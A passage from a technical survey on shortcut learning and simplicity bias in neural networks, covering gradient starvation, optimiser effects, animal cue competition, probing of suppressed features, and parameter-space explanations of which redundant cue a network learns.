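Starvation slows the learning of a second feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a network may never come to rely on a better feature, even though cross-entropy never reaches zero and so training can continue, because of the solution that training approaches. The *margin* of an example is yf, which is large when the network is confidently right. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear model towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

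One experiment used a task with 300 input numbers. One always equals the label, one is a shortcut that is ten times as large but right only 90% of the time, and the rest are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 10⁻⁹. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, it scored under 40% on data with the shortcut reversed.

The model relies more on the shortcut because it is large, so a small weight on it gives most examples a big margin. The model then memorises the exceptions from their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough shortcut, enough noise dimensions and few enough exceptions, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. Both features are linear here, so a preference for linear over nonlinear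 features cannot explain the result.

Their remedy is to reward equal margins. The perfect feature can give every example the same margin, but an imperfect shortcut gives the exceptions smaller ones. They propose several losses that penalise margins above some level, and count spectral decoupling as one of these. They note that their task breaks an assumption behind the starvation theorem, although spectral decoupling still works on it.

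The two explanations are closer than this suggests. If a network can set the output on each example separately, the spectral decoupling loss is lowest when σ(−m) = λm, where m is the margin. This equation is the same for every example, so every margin ends up equal, at about 3.4 when λ = 0.01. On the shifted two-moon data, a straight boundary gives points near the gap smaller margins than points farther away, and the network needs the vertical coordinate to make the margins equal.

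By the same reasoning, spectral decoupling fails when all margins are already equal, as in the invented example with x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. It would stop training at a lower logit, but the split between the features would follow the same path until then. When two cues are both perfect and each has the same strength in every example, equalizing the margins doesn't favor either cue.

Puli and colleagues' experiments also make the benefit of spectral decoupling look smaller. After they tuned the learning rate and weight decay, their ordinary networks reached 72.8% on the worst group in CelebA, compared with 40.4% in the earlier paper. Tuning those two settings alone changed the ordinary result by more than 20 points. Spectral decoupling reached 81.4%. All of these figures relied on validation images labelled by group. Spectral decoupling kept a real advantage when the researchers chose settings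 without group labels, scoring 70.3% against 57.5% for ordinary training.

### The choice of optimiser

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as the others. In its simplest form, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, so all four factors in the two-layer version of the invented example would grow at the same rate. When the larger feature contributed 3, the smaller would contribute 1 instead of 0.002.

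Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a similar difference in theory and experiment. They studied two-layer networks on clusters of points best separated by a bent boundary, and proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary using one coordinate, while the sign-only version of Adam learns a bent one using both. Their proof uses a loss whose gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, so gradient descent ignored the second coordinate without any starvation. Starvation therefore cannot be the whole explanation for simplicity bias.

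One experiment added a small coloured patch to images of handwritten digits, so that the patch and the digit each determined the class. With the patch colours swapped, a network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and one trained with Adam scored 86%.

They also used the stacked digits and photographs from Shah and colleagues' work, but with the digit agreeing with the label in 95% of images and the photograph in all of them. They report accuracy on the worst of four groups, defined by the label and the class that the digit indicates. With the digit blacked out, this accuracy was 1.7% for SGD and 20.6% for Adam. After they refitted only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group, it was 71.0% and 84.7% on the original test images. Even the SGD network had therefore encoded a good deal of information about the photographs that its original last layer did not use. In the perfectly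 redundant version, probes found only a faint trace of such information, and the 5% of exceptions may explain the difference. But some of the information could have been readable from the network before training.

The two-moon experiment had already shown that Adam does not always help. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each update so that all its main directions have equal size, and found a case in which SGD did better. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that identified the digit, so the pixel and the digit's shape were each sufficient to classify it.

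The network trained with SGD relied on the digit for much longer before the pixel began to matter, and it still favoured the digit at the end of training. Muon's network learned both from early on and ended up favouring the pixel. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, Muon had the advantage instead. They attribute this to SGD learning the stronger feature first, while Muon learns both together. Muon therefore helps if the stronger feature is the unwanted one and hurts if it is the wanted one. Both optimisers used the same training data, so an auditor cannot infer which feature a network favours from the data alone.

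### Blocking and overshadowing in animals

Psychologists have long known of similar competition between cues in animals. In *overshadowing*, which Pavlov described in 1927, an animal that learns about two cues together responds less to the weaker one than if it had learned about that cue alone. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fruit by a tree's strong smell and fails to recognise the tree by its shape in a season when the smell is gone. In blocking, mentioned earlier, the animal instead learns about one cue before it meets the other.

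Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that explains both effects by a shared error. After each trial, the strength Vᵢ of every cue present changes by:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ · β · (M − ΣV)

Here αᵢ is the cue's salience, β depends on the outcome (such as food), M is the total strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present. In blocking, the first cue has already brought ΣV close to M, so the second gains almost no strength. In overshadowing, both cues start at zero and divide M in proportion to their salience. Saliences of 9 and 1 would give a 9-to-1 split, as in the linear example above. The rule is gradient descent on squared error in a linear model, with salience setting how fast each cue's strength changes.

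Two cues trained separately to full strength should both weaken when they appear together, because their combined strength is then too large. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) explain this less obvious prediction.

On this account, the animal learns the losing cue only weakly or not at all. Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003) describe a rival account, the *comparator hypothesis*, in which an animal associates the outcome with every cue that occurs close to it in time and space. How strongly the animal responds to one cue depends on a comparison with the others. It fully learns an overshadowed cue, but the stronger cue suppresses the response.

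The two theories make different predictions about what happens if, after training, an experimenter *extinguishes* only the dominant cue by presenting it repeatedly without the outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner rule updates only cues that are present, so the strength of the overshadowed cue, which is absent from these trials, cannot change. The comparator hypothesis predicts that the response to the overshadowed cue will recover.

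Matzel, Schachtman and Miller reported such a recovery in 1985, and found that extinguishing a different trained cue did not produce it. Schachtman, Kasprow and colleagues (1992) cite that study, a 1981 study by Kaufman and Bolles, and another from 1987 as evidence that overshadowing is reversible. *Reminder-induced recovery of associations to an overshadowed stimulus* also reports recovery, using a different procedure. After a tone had overshadowed a flashing light for thirsty rats, showing them the light again outside the training context increased their later response to it.

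Results for blocking are more mixed. *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* reports that 200 extinction trials weakened blocking when rats had learned about both cues in a single phase, but not when they had learned about the dominant cue in an earlier phase. Not every kind of learning shows competition between cues. *Attribute Conditioning is insensitive to cue competition* found no overshadowing when people learned to associate stimuli with being healthy or unhealthy.

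The animal results expose a weakness in the grey-triangle test, although they do not show how neural networks work. Before extinction, an animal responds weakly to an overshadowed cue even when the cue appears alone, so removing the dominant cue from the input is not enough to reveal what the animal has learned. A network could behave the same way if its colour mechanism suppressed its shape mechanism even on grey images. An auditor would then have to disable the colour mechanism itself.

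## Colour, shape and texture: what happens to the cue that loses

Researchers can read a network's activations directly, before and after training, to see what it has learned about a losing cue, whereas psychologists can only infer this from an animal's behaviour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this in *What shapes feature representations?*, using images whose colour, shape and texture could each determine the label.

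Each image in the Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and angle. The dataset has 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images in total. The researchers trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on samples with seven classes. They held back three values of each feature, so that a network trained to name colours, for example, met unfamiliar shapes in testing.

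They then froze each network and trained linear probes to read colour, shape and texture from its upper layers. The probes' own training images combined the three features independently, so a probe could not predict shape from colour.

### What an untrained network already contains

Probes decoded all three features from AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights, at accuracies well above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes. In both networks, colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture. The probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50.

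Each image in a second dataset showed a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of a different letter (the texture). Probes identified either letter with over 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and with about 25% accuracy from an untrained ResNet-50. Chance accuracy was 4.3%.

Random weights can preserve this much because a random filter still responds differently to different inputs. Colour probably survives so well because red and blue regions produce different average activations with any filter. Texture depends on fine patterns that random filtering tends to blur together.

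Training on a single relevant feature made that feature more decodable, unless probes could already decode it perfectly. The irrelevant features became less decodable than in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance. "Feature suppression" here refers to this drop in decodability.

### When two cues are redundant

Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks on images in which two features always matched the label and the third was irrelevant. After training, one of the two was always much more decodable than the other. The table shows which one, and where the other became less decodable than it was in the untrained network.

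| Redundant pair | Network | More decodable cue | Where the other cue fell below the untrained level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | AlexNet | Colour | Last convolutional and first fully connected layers |
| Colour and shape | ResNet-50 | Colour | After the final pooling step |
| Shape and texture | AlexNet | Shape | Last convolutional layer |
| Shape and texture | ResNet-50 | Shape | None reported |

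The networks therefore used shape rather than texture, but colour rather than shape, although shape was a perfect predictor both times. In the networks trained on colour and shape, shape was harder to decode than in networks with random weights.

In each pair, the cue that was more decodable before training won. But two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule, and the experiment did not test colour against texture. It also measured how decodable the cues were, not how much the networks relied on them.

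Suppression depended surprisingly little on how well the second cue predicted the label. In another experiment, one cue predicted the label perfectly and the other matched it with a probability between 10% (no correlation) and 90%. The imperfect cue's decodability fell by about the same amount across most of that range, and rose slightly above its level before training only when the probability was 90%.

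Image networks also do not all favour colour, shape and texture in the same order. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting each image into small squares and shuffling them. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture. Natural cues differ in how well they predict the label, so these differences may reflect the data as much as the networks.

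### An easy cue against a better one

Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 bits to test whether a network could rely more on an easy cue than on a more predictive one. The first half of each string contained an easy feature that a linear rule could extract, and the second half contained a hard feature that required an XOR computation. They kept the hard feature's predictivity at 90% and varied the easy feature's from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each feature using data in which the other was uninformative.

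The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. But it already preferred the easy feature when that feature's predictivity was 80%, ten points below the hard feature's. A probe on the untrained network decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard one at chance (50%).

Probes of the trained networks recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear network, trained on 2,048 examples, helped very little. Probes could still decode individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, even from the half whose feature was not predictive. This does not mean the networks computed XOR. If two bits are each decoded with 80% accuracy and the errors are independent, their XOR will be right only 68% of the time. The networks had therefore not learned the hard feature when it lost, although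 they kept some information about the bits it depends on.

When training stops can affect which feature the network is found to rely on. With the easy feature at 65% predictivity, the network learned that feature first. Its reliance on the easy feature rose sharply, then declined as it learned the hard one. The small training set may also matter, since the networks Paren trained on far more data learned to use the better feature.

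### Varying availability directly

Colour and shape differ in many ways besides how decodable they are, so the Trifeature result cannot isolate the cause of the preference. Hermann and colleagues therefore built the artificial data described earlier, in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example starts from a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the "core" feature. Each number is drawn from a bell curve with mean μy and variance 1, so a larger μ gives a higher predictivity. The network receives a vector of 100 numbers:

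x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications that set each feature's availability.

Both numbers carry some information about the label, so using the shortcut is not always a mistake. The researchers therefore subtracted a statistically optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's and called the difference *shortcut bias*. The two hidden numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. At that correlation, if the shortcut predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

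The networks were trained on 3,200 examples and tested on a grid of 900 combinations. In one case, the network's shortcut bias was 0.53 out of a maximum of 1. Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than otherwise identical linear ones when both features had a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut was amplified 32 times as much as the core feature.

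In images, the counterpart to amplification is the number of pixels a feature occupies. In one test, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each predicted the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet-18 favoured the circle's colour even if it was less predictive. In photographs of birds placed on land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made networks rely more on the bird.

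### Why a ReLU network is biased, and what "unbiased" means for a linear one

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks using the *neural tangent kernel*. For two inputs, this is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. In the very wide, linearised networks described earlier, it stays almost fixed, so it determines which functions the network learns quickly.

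Let a₁ and a₂ be the availabilities of the two features, and μ₁ and μ₂ the means that set their predictivities. The analysis rescales one feature slightly and asks how much the learned function changes. The sensitivity ζᵢ is a derivative of the match between the old function and the new one. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, they first differ at the ninth derivative:

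|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = (5670 / N⁹) · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²), where N = a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²

The last bracket determines the sign, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of a and μ. If the features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one. The network is also more sensitive to a feature with 85% predictivity than to one with 90% once the first is about 1.24 times as available as the second. The formula gives only the direction of the preference. It assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data, and it replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

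The linear result is weaker than it sounds. With tightly clustered data, the linear kernel can learn only one function, which is proportional to:

a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂

Rescaling a feature therefore cannot change the match, and both sensitivities are zero. But if a₁ is three times a₂ and the means are equal, the first feature contributes nine times as much to the output as the second, as in the invented linear example with x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. By the usual definition of reliance, this linear model relies much more on the more available feature.

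The linear networks in the experiments avoided this because their features were imperfect and often disagreed. Squared error then has a single best linear function, and the weights can compensate for any rescaling. When two cues are perfectly redundant, many linear functions fit the data equally well, and rescaling a cue can affect how much the model relies on it. The result therefore does not show that a linear model will rely equally on redundant cues.

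### Measuring availability in real images

Availability is easy to set in artificial data but hard to measure in photographs. Paren notes that researchers disagree on what makes a feature simple. Proposed measures include the number of linear pieces in the feature's decision boundary, how well a probe can decode the feature before training, and the length of the shortest program that computes it.

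Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a measure based on the tangent kernel. Let K be the table of kernel values for every pair of training examples, and let g be a list of +1s and −1s that assigns each example a label according to some feature. The availability of g is:

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

A is high when examples that share a label under g also have similar gradients, so that learning one helps with the others. In the wide-network theory, training reduces the error along each eigenvector of K at a rate set by its eigenvalue, and A is high when g lies mostly along the eigenvectors where the error falls fastest.

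Shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on four datasets. After 1,000 training steps, the average difference was 0.098 for digits with a misleading colour, 0.016 for digits with a small patch in the corner, 0.020 for celebrity portraits and 0.015 for bird photographs. For the bird photographs, the reported spread between runs was 0.045, three times the difference. Enlarging the patch raised the patch label's score.

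For the photographs, some of this agreement is circular, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut label by looking at what the trained network predicted on test images. In the bird photographs, for example, the label was "waterbird" only if a waterbird was in front of water. The method also cannot discover a shortcut that nobody has named.

Their pretraining experiment is more informative about causes because it changed the starting network and kept the data fixed. The task was to distinguish dogs from cats when most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. A ResNet-18 with random starting weights depended on the shortcut label, which also had the higher availability. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, depended more on the true label, which now had the higher availability. This supports the idea behind the Trifeature result that what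 a network already encodes when training starts affects which cue it learns to use.

Lim and colleagues also report a case with several shortcuts in which the availability measure failed. They made the birds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. Its final predictions followed the background more closely than the true label, yet the background label had lower availability throughout. The network had first learned to answer "land bird" for every image, which is right 78% of the time. The true label was closer to this constant answer than the background label was, so it had higher availability. The background predicted 95% of the labels, but the network learned it later, so the measure did not reflect its greater influence on the final predictions.

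The training schedule can also change whether a network learns a feature at all. Paren trained transformers on a single parity feature of 18 bits. After 10,000 steps, test accuracy was 75.7% with 8,000 different examples and 50.1% with 80,000, because greater variety slowed learning. After 100,000 steps, test accuracy with the larger dataset was 100%. Anyone who inspected only the shorter run would have concluded that the network could not learn the feature.

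### Whether a cue's early reliability matters

If the starting network affects the outcome, making a shortcut unreliable early in training might make a network less likely to rely on it later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this by laying faint textures over CIFAR-10 photographs, one for each of the ten classes. In the first phase of training, they varied how often the texture matched the object. In the second, the texture strongly predicted the class for every network. The table shows accuracy on images whose texture belonged to the wrong class, averaged over two network designs.

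| Texture matches object in first phase | Before second phase | After 1 epoch of it | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column of results mostly reflects predictivity, since those networks had seen only the first kind of data. The later columns show the effect of history, and almost none of the benefit survived a single epoch. (With simpler images, of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network kept more of the benefit, scoring 63.3% after one epoch if the texture had matched 25% of the time at first.) Degrading the images early on did not help if the texture still predicted the label perfectly.

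We cannot tell from these scores whether the second phase destroyed the networks' object features or outweighed them. In a separate test, Park and colleagues froze seven image representations, mostly from pretrained networks, and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. As the texture's match rate rose from 10% to 100%, average accuracy on the conflicting images fell from 56.9% to 11.4%. The representations had not changed, so the object information that these classifiers did not use was still available to another classifier. The test does not measure early learning, because the underlying networks learned nothing from the textures.

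### Comparing a probe with the untrained network

An auditor who probes only the trained network can easily misread the Trifeature results. A probe can identify the large letter from an untrained AlexNet with over 60% accuracy. If the accuracy after training were 50%, training would have made the letter's shape harder to decode. An auditor who saw only the 50% might conclude that the network had learned the shape, because that is more than ten times the chance rate. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) report an even higher baseline in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, where a probe could decode an easy linear feature from untrained networks with at least 98% accuracy.

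Trained and untrained networks have to be compared layer by layer, because decodability also falls with depth in an untrained AlexNet. The same decodability may count as suppression in one layer and as an improvement in the next.

A weakly represented feature can also be important to a network's output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. It reported both perfectly on new data, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard feature for only about 5%. An auditor who looked at the main directions of variation would see two clusters defined by the easy feature and could miss that the network also computes the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so its size partly reflects the order of learning.

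It is less clear why training would weaken a losing cue instead of leaving it alone. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found one possible mechanism in a small network that had to compress 16 features into four internal numbers. After they trained it to stop reporting one feature, further training on only the other 15 outputs could weaken that feature's contribution inside the network, because it shared the four numbers with the other features and interfered with them. Flexible probes could still detect traces of it. The researchers suppressed this feature deliberately, and nobody has shown that redundant colour and shape compete in the same way.

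Training the Trifeature networks is best described as weakening the losing cue without erasing it. Random weights had already passed along most of the information that remained, so the networks came closer to never learning the cue than to learning it and not using it. The low decodability also counts against a shape mechanism masked by colour, since a mechanism that could determine the answer should make shape easier to decode near the output. But the probes were run only on coloured images, so they would have missed a mechanism that works only when colour is missing.

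## Sprites, faces and coloured digits: cue complexity and the amount of data

In the Trifeature experiments, networks preferred the cue that a probe could decode more easily before training. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues compared more cues, including some from photographs of faces, and looked for an explanation in *parameter space*, the space of all possible settings of a network's weights. They argue that far more of these settings produce simple rules than complicated ones, which makes training more likely to end at a simple rule.

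### A training set in which every cue works

The training sets extend the diagonal of the grid of coloured triangles and squares to several cues, each with L values. For example, every image with the first colour also has the first shape, the first size and the label 1. The other values are matched in the same way, so each cue alone is sufficient to predict the label.

The test images contain all combinations in equal proportions. With K cues, the accuracy of a network f for cue k is:

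acc_k(f) = (1/Lᴷ) × Σ Pr[ f(x) = value of cue k in x ]

The sum runs over the Lᴷ combinations. A network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% for colour and 1/L for every other cue, because each colour occurs equally often with each shape and size.

The first dataset, dSprites, consists of small squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background. Scimeca and colleagues added colour to its existing cues and used three values each of colour, shape, scale (object size) and orientation. The second, UTKFace, has about 33,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and Scimeca and colleagues used two values of each. They trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as patches. They repeated each experiment ten times with different starting weights.

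### Colour on sprites, ethnicity on faces

On the sprites, all three architectures scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer scored at chance (33.3%) for the other cues. ResNet-20 also used those cues a little, scale most, then shape, then orientation.

On the faces, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though the fully connected network's results varied more between runs. Scimeca and colleagues see a danger for fairness, because if ethnicity and age predict a label equally well in the training data, a network will tend to use ethnicity unless someone intervenes.

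No single cue accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal faces. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled. Or the networks may have combined the labelled cues. A network that took a majority vote among age, gender and ethnicity would be right on every diagonal face, but would match each cue on only 75% of the full set of combinations.

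The researchers then trained new networks on images in which the favourite cue varied at random. These networks relied mainly on scale for the sprites and gender for the faces, so the losing cues were learnable, but this does not show whether the original networks had learned them. As in the randomisation test on slabs, the favourite cue was always present, and the researchers did not probe the networks' activations. The losing cues could therefore have been unlearned, unread or masked.

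### Flat regions, basins and paths

Scimeca and colleagues wanted to compare colour networks with shape networks, but training on the diagonal images almost always produced colour networks. They therefore trained on all combinations of the cues, with labels that followed one chosen cue. A network that learns shape this way also classifies every diagonal image correctly, so the colour networks and the shape networks occupy separate regions within the larger set of networks that solve the diagonal task.

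The researchers first measured how quickly the loss on the diagonal images rose when they moved a ResNet-20's weights in random directions. The loss rose steeply around orientation networks but slowly around colour networks, so the colour networks sat in a wide, flat region. The differences were smaller for faces and did not fully match the order of preference. By one measure of curvature, the loss surface was steepest around the gender networks, although networks trained on the diagonal faces preferred gender to age.

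They next estimated each cue's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which training leads to a network that uses that cue. They took a network that used a known cue, added a random change to its weights, retrained it for 50 epochs and checked which cue it then used. They measured the basin's size by how large the change had to be before the network stopped using its original cue. Large enough changes turned networks that used shape, scale or orientation into colour networks, but colour networks still used colour after large changes. From largest to smallest, the basins were those of colour, shape, scale and orientation, whereas ResNet-20 preferred scale to shape.

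For the faces, the order was ethnicity, gender, then age, which matched the order of preference. But the altered face networks did not return to a clear reliance on any one cue after retraining.

Finally, the researchers built curved paths through parameter space between networks that used different cues, keeping the diagonal loss close to zero throughout. Reliance usually switched once along each path, and quickly. On the path from colour to orientation, networks used colour until near the orientation end. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that networks using colour are more abundant, although one path is a very small sample of a space with so many dimensions. An auditor who monitored only the loss on ordinary images along this path would see no change when the network switched from colour to orientation.

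*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes a general problem with measures of flatness. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same. But the curvature of the loss falls by a factor of 100 in the first layer's weights and rises by a factor of 100 in the second's. The same function can therefore look flat or sharp. Measuring the total volume of the region of almost constant loss does not solve the problem, because Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite around every such solution.

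This affects the sprite and face results, because the basin sizes and curvature figures use plain distances in parameter space. Small errors in distance could also hide enormous differences in volume. In a network with 273,000 weights, a region 1% wider in every direction has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume. The basin experiment still shows directly that retraining tends to lead to colour, but it cannot show how much of parameter space each rule occupies.

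### Simple functions and random weights

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the *Kolmogorov complexity* of each cue. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute this in general, so as a substitute they trained ResNet-20s of different widths to name one cue at a time, and recorded the number of weights in the smallest network with an error below 1% on the training images.

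| Cue | Preference (ResNet-20) | Basin size | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1st | 1st | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2nd | 3rd | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3rd | 2nd | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4th | 4th | more than 273,000 |

The number of weights follows the order of preference exactly, but there are only four cues, and the researchers give no weight counts for the faces. The count for orientation is a lower limit, because none of the networks they tried learned it to the required accuracy. Shah and colleagues also measured simplicity differently for slabs, by the number of linear pieces.

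The link between complexity and parameter space comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. If someone sets a network's weights at random, the probability P(f) of obtaining a particular function f obeys:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the upper limit on the probability.

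Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a small ReLU network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. All the frequent functions were simple, judged by how much a compression program could shorten their lists of outputs. They estimated by extrapolation that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

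The theory behind the bound implies that if random weights produce some functions much more often than others, the frequent ones must be simple, but it does not prove that networks favour any functions. The bound also applies to one function at a time. Many functions agree with colour on the training images and differ elsewhere, and the same is true of shape. To show that colour networks take up more of parameter space, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the functions of each kind, and there are far more complex functions than simple ones.

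To get from random weights to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent is almost equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the training data, so it usually finds the most common kind of solution. This is close to the *volume hypothesis*, which says that trained networks generalise well because solutions that generalise well occupy most of the solution space.

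*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested this hypothesis on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. It used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights fit a set of handwritten digits perfectly, and how accurate those settings typically were on new digits. With 30 training digits, a typical setting that fit them all classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, while a network trained by gradient descent classified 58.7% correctly. With 600 training digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

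Gradient descent therefore found unusually good solutions rather than picking evenly, especially when data were scarce. The gap generally shrank as the training set grew. But Pakman and colleagues measured accuracy on digits of the same kind as the training digits, without competing cues. Adding digits rules out more wrong solutions, whereas adding diagonal sprites never rules out colour or shape, so the narrowing gap does not show that the amount of data would determine the choice of cue in a large diagonal dataset.

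The volume of a low-loss region also depends on the data used to measure the loss. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on all of MNIST and others on small parts of it. Both kinds fit the small parts, and the networks trained on all of MNIST generalised much better. Yet when Fan and colleagues measured the loss on a small part, these networks sat in much smaller regions. Measuring the loss on more data shrank almost every region, but shrank those of the poorer networks faster.

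By the same reasoning, a network that uses colour may occupy a wide region only because no image in the diagonal data contradicts it. A blue triangle labelled "triangle" raises its loss, and enough such images would remove it from the set of solutions. Fan and colleagues also found exceptions to the preference for large regions. In modular arithmetic and in a task with spiral-shaped data, training on small datasets found solutions that occupied less volume than those found with larger datasets.

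### Simplicity as a property of the architecture

Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the order of preference depends on the cues and not on the architecture, since three very different networks had the same order. Two later papers give reason to doubt this. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) gave random weights to many kinds of network and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. One measure was frequency, which is high when the output changes rapidly as the input varies.

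ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with other activation functions, such as tanh or a sine wave, produced more complex functions as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, favoured simpler functions, and so did layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. Multiplying activations together, as transformers do in their attention layers, favoured more complex functions. Network width made no difference.

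All three networks trained on sprites and faces contain components that favour simplicity. The fully connected network uses ReLU, ResNet-20 uses ReLU and residual connections, and vision transformers use residual connections and layer normalisation. Their agreement may therefore come from this shared bias. The measured complexities also reflect only how few weights a ResNet needs to represent each cue. A network with different components might need more weights for scale than for shape.

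Teney and colleagues also changed a network's architecture and observed which cue it used. They placed handwritten digits beside a band of uniform brightness and trained networks to output a number that both the digit and the band indicated. They multiplied the input to each activation function φ by a constant α, so that a layer with weights W and biases b computed:

φ(α(Wx + b))

For tanh, sine and Gaussian activation functions, a larger α made the untrained network's function more complex. After training, networks with a small α relied on brightness. Networks with an intermediate α predicted better from the digit, but those with a very large α predicted less well from it. The band was random in 3% of the training images, so the digit was a slightly better predictor than the band and the two cues were not perfectly redundant.

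The second paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used redundant cues and let a training procedure design the activation function, which was represented by about fifty points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network while the activation function stayed fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve the trained network's accuracy on separate validation images.

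They applied this to images that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, each of which indicated the image's class out of ten. An ordinary ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was 10%, or chance, when only the photograph was informative. They then designed an activation function using validation images in which only the photograph was informative. A new network with this activation function relied more on the photograph, even though both parts still predicted the label in its training data.

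This is direct evidence that the architecture influences the choice between redundant cues, but the influence was limited. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data in which only the photograph was informative. Networks that trained for long enough also ended up relying mainly on the digit, so gradient descent still played a part. The method also required someone to know in advance that the photograph was the right cue. Mucsányi and colleagues say any such method needs further information of this kind.

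### How more data can change the feature

None of these accounts explains how the choice should change as a dataset grows, but the compression theory of Marty and colleagues does. For a rule p and N training examples, the part of the total description length that depends on the choice of rule has an expected value of:

cost(p) = L(p) + N × E[ D(p* ‖ p) ]

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D(p* ‖ p) is the number of extra bits needed to record a label using the rule's probabilities instead of the true probabilities p*, and E averages this over inputs. The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples.

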